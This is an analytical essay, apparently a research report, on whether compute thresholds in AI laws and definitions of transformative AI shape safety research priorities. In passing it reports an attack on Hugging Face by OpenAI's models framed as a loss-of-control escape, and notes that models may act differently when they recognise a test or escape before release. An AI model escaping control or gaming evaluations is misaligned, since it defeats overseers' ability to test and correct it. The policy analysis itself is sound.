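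The Code kept the broad wording for the risks companies must consider, but narrowed the list of risks they must all test for. The first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination and automated AI research among the main systemic risks, but neither is among the four in the final version. A company must still consider whether its model could help someone concentrate power, but it has considerable discretion to decide whether that risk is serious enough to study further.

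Even the narrowed list covers more than the American laws do. The Code's cyber offence category includes helping people to carry out attacks, so the case of the gang that supervised its model would count. Laboratories that follow the Code also need people who can measure manipulation, whereas complying with SB 53 doesn't require them.

### Models that fall below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. This is the developer's own account, since Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figure, like the states' count, includes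 reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

An invented model shows what follows. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers it adjusts during training) on 20 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, the first stage takes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25.

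Suppose reinforcement learning adds another 2 × 10^25, for a total of 8 × 10^25, and the finished model can break into well-protected computer systems.

The total is eight times the EU threshold, so the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, though it can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

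In California, New York and Illinois, this model is not a frontier model. If the company has never trained or started to train a larger one, it has no duties under these laws, even with $50 billion in revenue. If it has trained a larger one, it is a large frontier developer, but its framework, published reports and incident reports need to cover only its frontier models. California and Illinois encourage companies to report incidents involving other models but don't require it. The Illinois audit wouldn't cover those models either, because it checks compliance with the same duties.

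Anthropic is probably like the company with a larger model. Vladimir Nesov noted that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that Opus 5.5 did too. He thought several earlier Opus models were probably below the threshold.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 FLOPs threshold alone had left the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

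A lower threshold might not have made the attack reportable, though. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, the attack would have to do more than $1 billion of damage or involve deceiving OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. An attack that did none of these things would not be reportable in any of the three states, however much compute the models had used. To cover such escapes, laws would need to change the harm test as well as the threshold.

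### The case for counting operations

The main advantage of training compute is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, as in the calculation above. SB 53 relies on this to cover anyone who has started training a model and intends to exceed the threshold. Nobody has to wait for the finished model or argue about whether it is intelligent. A university with a few hundred chips can tell in minutes that the law doesn't apply to it.

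California's legislators seem to value a simple test that lets developers know early whether they are covered and lets outsiders verify the answer. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must consider these qualities when it recommends whether to update the definitions.

Kaplan's disclosure weakens the claim about outside verification. Public estimates of the training compute for Claude models had typically been too high, so outsiders could easily have believed that SB 53 covered models it didn't. Companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, so journalists and rivals generally can't check them, though a regulator with access to a company's records could.

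The larger objection is that a fixed number loses its meaning as methods improve. Barnett (2025) points out that developers can make AI more capable either by spending more compute or by using more efficient algorithms, and a compute threshold detects only the spending. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate held for the largest models, the compute needed for a given level of ability after *t* years would be

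10^26 / 6^*t*.

About 1.18 years passed between the signing of SB 53 and Kaplan's statement. By then, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 operations would have fallen to about 1.2 × 10^25. Measured by ability, the legal threshold had become roughly eight times more lenient without anyone amending it.

IT之家 reports that Anthropic described a threshold of 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it improves tenfold in about 15 months. The lower threshold would therefore cover roughly what SB 53 covered when it passed, but further efficiency gains would undo the change by early 2028. If efficiency only tripled each year, the change would last about 25 months.

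The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has the opposite worry. In October, he attacked an Anthropic-written draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His worry is compatible with McCandlish's complaint, because as chips get cheaper, more start-ups will be able to afford 10^25 operations, while the leading companies learn to do more with fewer. A fixed threshold can therefore cover both too many small companies and too few dangerous models. McCandlish also said that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

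Developers can also keep a capable model below the compute threshold by training it on the output of a larger one. The states count the compute used for a model's original training and any later modifications. But a small model trained from scratch on a large model's answers is arguably a new model, so its total wouldn't include the compute used to train the large one.

Specialised models are another gap. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same compute threshold. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller developers' models may come to pose a catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

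### Other ways to trigger a duty

A legal threshold based on capability would cover the hypothetical model because it would depend on whether the model can break into protected systems, not on how it was trained. But a developer can't tell whether a model meets the threshold until it has trained at least part of it, and it has to test the model to find out whether the law requires testing. Developers that run their own tests may be tempted to make them easy, and a capable model may perform differently when it recognises a test.

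Revenue is much easier to check. A law covering every general-purpose model from a company with over $500 million in sales would include all of Anthropic's models. The three states use revenue only to add duties for companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. A revenue test alone would miss a start-up that had raised $3 billion and sold nothing, and would require paperwork for a large company's harmless small models.

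A regulator could instead designate models one at a time. The European Commission can do this for a model below the 10^25 threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission can consider benchmark results, how independently the model acts and how many people use it. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model it has missed. This is the most flexible method, but it needs expert staff, takes time and exposes the regulator to lawsuits.

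Another possibility is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning and is often expressed as perplexity, the score described earlier. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, so a limit based on it would become outdated more slowly. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how well they hack.

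The EU's combination seems the most sensible of these. Compute is an easy first filter, but companies can argue that a model above the threshold isn't advanced enough to matter, and the Commission can add a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature do so.

### The three federal bills

By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The bills differ mainly in what triggers a company's duties and who checks that it has met them.

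Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would apply mainly at release, since a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations, not the government, would do the checking. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. In July, *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) had described the original version as potentially the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

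Under the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before release, because a model can help build its successor, or escape, without ever being sold. The government could also require a company to limit how fast its capabilities grow or the resources that go into its models. It could require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

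That power depends on the speed of change, not on the size of one model. A company could become subject to it with a series of efficient models that each used less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's research threshold, described earlier, is similarly based on the speed of change and has proved hard to measure.

The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest on harm. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and Hashim and colleagues describe no requirement of 50 victims. "Unintended" suggests accidents and alignment failures more than misuse, though much would depend on whose intentions counted. The comparison doesn't mention any bill that would block a model because of job losses or concentration of power. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after 18 months, but the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

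Anthropic's draft would bring the states' harm test into federal law. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). If Congress adopted that wording, federal law would also leave out harms that build up slowly.

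### Whether any law has changed research

There is little public evidence that any of these laws has changed what safety researchers study or whom companies hire, partly because the laws are only starting to take effect. SB 53 has applied only since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year after that. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, was still discussing the choices California faces in putting its law into practice.

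Any effect would also be hard to see, because the laws largely require what the biggest companies were already doing. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". A law like this may do more to stop companies from cutting safety work than to start new work, and nobody can observe the cuts they would otherwise have made.

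The best evidence that these laws affect safety research is that OpenAI, as described earlier, addressed harmful manipulation and loss of control in a document about new legal requirements. Both are among the four risks listed in the EU's Code, which suggests that OpenAI added them because of the Code's wording. But their inclusion in a compliance document doesn't show that any researchers changed what they work on.

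Anthropic provides some evidence the other way. If Nesov's guess about the Opus models is right, Claude Opus 4.6 used fewer than 10^26 operations and SB 53 did not apply to it. Anthropic would then have published its sabotage report on the model because of its own promise, not because state law required it.

Audits are the most likely source of new jobs, since Illinois will require auditors who understand frontier models and have no financial stake in the developer. But Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. If auditing firms start recruiting this winter, the Illinois law will probably not be the main reason.

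## Whether definitions cause research priorities or follow from them

The effect of a definition of transformative AI on research priorities is hard to trace. If an organisation defines transformative AI as superintelligence and spends its money on alignment, the definition may have led it to that work, or the organisation may have already wanted to do the work and chosen a definition to match.

If definitions do shape priorities, three things should happen:

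1. Research changes after a definition changes.
2. Groups that are alike in other ways study different things if they use different definitions.
3. People who choose research give the definition as a reason.

Definitions and research priorities can also match for four other reasons. People may choose their priorities first and word the definition to fit. Shared beliefs, such as that machines will soon outthink people, may shape both the definition and the priorities. An organisation may do the research its staff know how to do, so a company full of programmers will tend to find programming solutions. Or researchers may choose what is easy to measure and publish. Several of these can be true at once.

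### Why Karnofsky funded work on AI risk

The best evidence that a definition influenced a decision comes from Karnofsky, who wrote the definition. He said in 2016 that the 10 percent forecast, which relied on the definition allowing many routes to transformative AI, was important to ranking AI risk as highly as Open Philanthropy planned to. Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff* later gave a similar reason, saying that the funder began this work "in part because we thought AI had the potential to be transformative".

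The forecast also made technical research look more useful. Karnofsky had once given weight to the argument that early technical work would be wasted because AI methods would change too much before transformative AI arrived. In the companion post on funding, Karnofsky explained that a real chance of arrival within 20 years had weakened this argument. Twenty years also counted as urgent for a philanthropist, because building up a field of research can take that long. Without the forecast, AI risk would still have been one of the funder's causes, but with a lower priority.

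It is less clear that widening a definition should raise a cause's priority. Suppose a funder ranks causes by expected harm, and each route to transformative AI has a probability *p* and a harm *h*. The total is the sum of *p* × *h* over all the routes. Say there is a 6 percent chance of a generally capable system, with a harm of 100, and another 4 percent chance of something narrower, such as a leap in surveillance, with a harm of 30. The total is

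0.06 × 100 + 0.04 × 30 = 7.2.

The wider definition raises the probability of "transformative AI" from 6 to 10 percent without making the world more dangerous. It is useful if the funder would otherwise have forgotten the narrower routes, but a funder who multiplies the whole 10 percent by 100 will overstate the expected harm by almost 40 percent. Karnofsky at least partly avoided this mistake by noting that only some kinds of transformative AI could cause a catastrophic accident.

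The order of events suggests that interest in AI risk came before the definition. The post that defined the term begins with an announcement that AI risk would be a major priority that year. In 2015, Karnofsky's organisation had already briefly investigated the dangers of systems that could do "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform", a description closer to AGI than to transformative AI.

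In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) doesn't mention any definition when describing how his interest in AI risk developed. He first encountered the idea in 2007 and assumed that experts had good reasons not to worry. Getting to know AI researchers, and seeing how people received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, persuaded him that no academic field had really taken responsibility for the problem. He also came to think better of effective altruism, a movement trying to do as much good as possible, whose community had raised the issue early.

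Shared beliefs probably explain much of the link between definitions and research priorities. For the forecast, Karnofsky relied most on three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He described them as close friends he had met through effective altruism and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and acknowledged that they weren't a representative sample of researchers.

The definition came from the funder's usual way of comparing causes. Karnofsky began by asking what the most significant developments in history were and whether a given cause could match them. That question led him to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and from there to the definition's wording. In this sense the funder's priorities came first, though this doesn't imply that anyone chose the wording to justify a favourite grant.

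The definition also didn't determine which risks to work on. It covers mass unemployment caused by transformative AI as well as misuse and accidents. Karnofsky ranked economic disruption lower because it would probably develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others. A year later, Dewey, the funder's program officer, began the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* with "strategic risks" from the way powerful actors might react to advanced AI, because the effective altruism community had tended to emphasise these less. The funder didn't need a new definition to give these risks more attention.

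The funder's wording has also changed. *Key Writings* describes transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically change civilisation, which seems to exclude the narrower systems that mattered to Karnofsky's forecast. It links to the 2016 definition but doesn't mention the difference. Somebody would probably have noticed the discrepancy if the exact wording had been guiding grants.

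### A rule for what counts as research

A definition can also determine which work people recognise as part of a field. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) listed research on the safety of transformative AI, partly to help donors compare organisations. It had about 360 formal papers from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant safety focus, and about 570 items of other kinds, for which its coverage was less complete.

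Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was "directly motivated by" the challenge of making transformative AI go well and contributed something substantial to meeting it. A paper didn't need to mention transformative AI, but they excluded it if its authors would probably have written it without any such concern. They generally left out work on the safety of self-driving cars and kept work on the foundations of decision theory for AGI.

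This rule can separate two almost identical papers. Suppose two teams prove that small changes to a photograph can't fool their image classifiers. One team wants safer cars, and the other thinks transformative AI will need the same mathematics. Only the second team's paper belongs in the database.

Steinhardt raised a real case like this in the comments. The database included DeepMind's work on robustness, which means keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile, but omitted university papers on nearly the same topics. He worried that judging motivation favoured well-known safety organisations over junior researchers. Riedel replied that a consistent rule would probably exclude most of the DeepMind papers too. Riedel added the university papers for now, but expected a later review to remove them.

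The database could have influenced donors, though there is no evidence of how much it affected donations. It also can't show that the idea of transformative AI leads people to do research, because Riedel and Deibel included only work they thought the idea had motivated. This inclusion rule still allowed work on structural risk, since a category called "meta safety" covered governance, forecasting and policy.

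*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) used the database to test language models. The instructions began with Karnofsky's short definition, nearly word for word, followed by the rules. The models were given 50 labelled examples and had to classify 1,639 more papers. On a measure of accuracy called F1, where 1 is perfect, GPT-3 scored 0.66 and paid crowdworkers scored 0.61. The crowdworkers averaged 0.74 across all eleven RAFT tasks, so this one was harder for them than average.

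The crowdworkers' difficulty isn't surprising, because a title and abstract often don't reveal why somebody wrote a paper. Riedel described the criteria as subjective and expected that he and Deibel had made mistakes in applying them. If people can't easily tell what a definition covers, they probably rely on other clues, such as where the author works.

More recent guides to the field use different boundaries. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety 2025* covers technical work meant to prevent "large unintended negative effects" from future systems. It explicitly excludes misuse, policy, resilience and indirect risks. *AI Safety World*, a map of organisations, includes only those that aim to reduce existential risk from AI. A project to protect hospitals from criminals who use AI would be outside the review's scope, and would appear on the map only if its founders also wanted to prevent an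 existential catastrophe. A donor who relied on either guide might think that hardly anyone was working to protect hospitals from these criminals.

Funders also have their own boundaries. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, has used the term "systemic AI safety" for work on the settings in which people use AI. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives stronger cyberdefences as an example of such work. The hospital project would easily fit this category, regardless of its founders' views on extinction.

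### What safety researchers publish

If definitions drive research, their influence should show in the topics people publish on. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the category that best fit its title and abstract.

A much larger and newer count, *How Much of ML Research Is About AI Safety?* (2026), used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019 and found 2,328 on AI safety.

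| Kind of work | Company papers, 2022–24 | Conference papers, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, oversight and understanding models | 74% (59 papers) | 60% (1,406 papers) |
| Robustness, misuse and dangerous abilities | 26% (21) | 36% (841) |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0% (0) | 2% (45) |
| Policy, governance and strategy | Not counted | 1% (34) |
| Welfare of AI systems | Not counted | Under 0.1% (2) |

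(The table merges the original topics into rough groups. Work on robustness, for example, can prevent accidents as well as misuse.)

Comparing the companies partly tests whether similar groups with different definitions study different things. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, while DeepMind's researchers grade it by performance and generality. Yet none of the three companies published a paper on the safety of interactions between AI systems. DeepMind did study how AI agents interact, but Delaney and colleagues didn't count that research as safety work. The comparison covers too few papers to rule out smaller differences between the companies.

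Research on biological weapons is harder to explain if definitions drive research. These weapons appear in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety plans, in the three state laws and in the EU's Code. Yet only 3 of the 2,328 conference papers were mainly about biological risk, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Publishing a detailed test for bioweapons could help an attacker, and building one takes biologists as well as programmers. Interpretability researchers can work on small models and publish almost everything.

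The conference count shows that formal definitions of danger poorly predict what researchers publish at these conferences. It doesn't show that people neglect biological risk, because it leaves out company reports, blog posts and unpublished work.

Companies also have commercial reasons to favour some topics. Better use of human feedback in training was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' map, with 39 percent of the papers. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to insult customers. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have much less reason to study interactions between AI systems or to develop systems that are safe by design. They suggested that these areas might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities.

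Training on human feedback is another case where the label changed after the research did. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that papers on the subject rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, by which time the technique had become a standard method and "stopped being a safety topic".

The field's growth doesn't closely follow any change of definition either. Safety papers made up 0.3 percent of those accepted at the three conferences in 2019, 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.2 percent in 2024 and 8.3 percent in 2026. The sharp rise came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had links to a known safety organisation or funder, but by 2026 only 150 of 954 did. Open Philanthropy helped fund at least 120 papers over the whole period, far more than any other philanthropic funder, but most of the recent growth came from people outside the community where Open Philanthropy's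 definition was influential.

Events probably explain much of this growth, but none of the four rival explanations includes them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting in May, revised the previous year's priorities because of developments such as more capable AI agents and growing misuse. Neither development required anyone to redefine transformative AI.

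Counts like these depend on definitions too. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences, and describes the definitions given to the models as the main design decision. Each paper could be assigned to only one field. Discrimination and loss of privacy counted as AI ethics, while misalignment, misuse and catastrophic risk counted as AI safety.

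Silva found that 78 percent of ethics papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, but only 11 percent of safety papers did. The sorting rule must account for some of that gap, since a study of a chatbot that gave Black patients worse medical advice would count as ethics, however dangerous the advice was. The rule does less to explain Silva's finding that 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics. That finding fits the explanation that researchers choose what they can easily measure, though machine learning researchers use automated metrics for most things.

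Silva argues that the boundary is unjust because it treats some people's suffering as a catastrophe and other people's as bias. Most company safety plans have no threshold for racial discrimination, but Nvidia's plan covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an ethics committee. A useful test would be whether Nvidia's researchers study discrimination more than researchers at similar companies whose plans omit it.

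### Whether safety should mean preventing catastrophe

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to defining the field in terms of catastrophe. They argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including work on bias, privacy and lost jobs.

Their first argument is that catastrophe doesn't explain what existing safety research has in common. Most technical work uses current models, and much of it applies equally to small and large harms. For example, a language model can produce hate speech and explain how to build a bomb because its training data contained both kinds of material, so separating the two problems hides their common cause.

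They also worry about gatekeeping. Two teams might run similar experiments, but only one might claim that the results will help with dangerous future systems, usually the team that already accepts the catastrophic view. This worry closely resembles Steinhardt's complaint about the database.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue on practical grounds that a narrow definition automatically gives present harms lower priority and keeps experts on those harms out of policy discussions. It could also let companies talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the same conferences to publish work on present harms and on distant catastrophes, and they think laboratories shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

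The obvious objection is that extinction would be so much worse than other harms that preventing it deserves its own field. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that other issues would "cease to even matter" once everyone was extinct. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that under their definition, work on catastrophe could still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect it wouldn't always do so.

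Their answer is fair, but their comparison assumes too much. They imagine a community that adopts the broad definition and also ranks every project by how much harm it would prevent, which would of course make it good at preventing harm. A real community with the same definition might still favour fashionable or easily measured work. Work on catastrophes could then lose out unfairly, because a researcher can show that a hiring tool has become less biased but can't show that a disaster has become less likely.

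A separate field can also protect work that nobody else is doing. This argument was strong in 2016, when Karnofsky found no established field that covered the risks of advanced AI. It is weaker now that 8 percent of papers at leading conferences are about safety. A funder can still specialise in catastrophic risks without claiming that nothing else counts as safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also make the causal claim that a field's boundaries affect who works together and whose research gets funded. This is plausible and consistent with Silva's data. More than half of the 254 papers focused on race appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5 percent of all the papers. But the people who attend those conferences also differ from other researchers in training and interests, so the two groups might have stayed apart under any definition.

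### Evidence for the four possible effects

A definition could affect safety research by setting its scope, changing when people expect to need it, determining what laboratories measure, or triggering a duty. The evidence for these four effects varies a good deal.

Definitions clearly affect which research people count, as the database and the later field guides show, but there is less evidence that they change which research people do. For instance, Google DeepMind's reasons for leaving structural risks out of its safety plan would apply under almost any definition of AGI. A funder could test whether definitions change priorities by giving reviewers the same twenty grant proposals but different definitions of transformative AI. If reviewers who saw "superintelligence" ranked work on surveillance lower than reviewers who saw Karnofsky's definition did, the wording would be the likely cause.

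Karnofsky's testimony is good evidence that a forecast of when transformative AI would arrive affected how much priority AI risk received, and the forecast depended partly on a broad definition. It seems to have affected the amount of work more than whether to do it. Rewording a survey question can move the expected date by decades, but this need not change what a funder should choose, as the earlier example of a ten-year programme showed.

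Definitions of AGI led directly to GDPval and to Hendrycks and colleagues' 100-point score, but both measure general ability, not safety. In safety research, tests often seem to shape definitions instead, since OpenAI chooses which dangers its Preparedness Framework covers partly by which tests are available.

The strongest evidence that definitions cause research priorities comes from rules that require somebody to act. For both OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's sabotage report, the threshold was worded before the work began, and the company cited the rule as its reason, though OpenAI was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face.

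However, neither threshold used a definition of transformative AI. One concerned hacking and the other automated research, and the people who wrote them were already worried about those dangers. The thresholds existed because of those priorities, but a written threshold can still hold a company to its priorities later, when competitors are catching up and a pause has become expensive.
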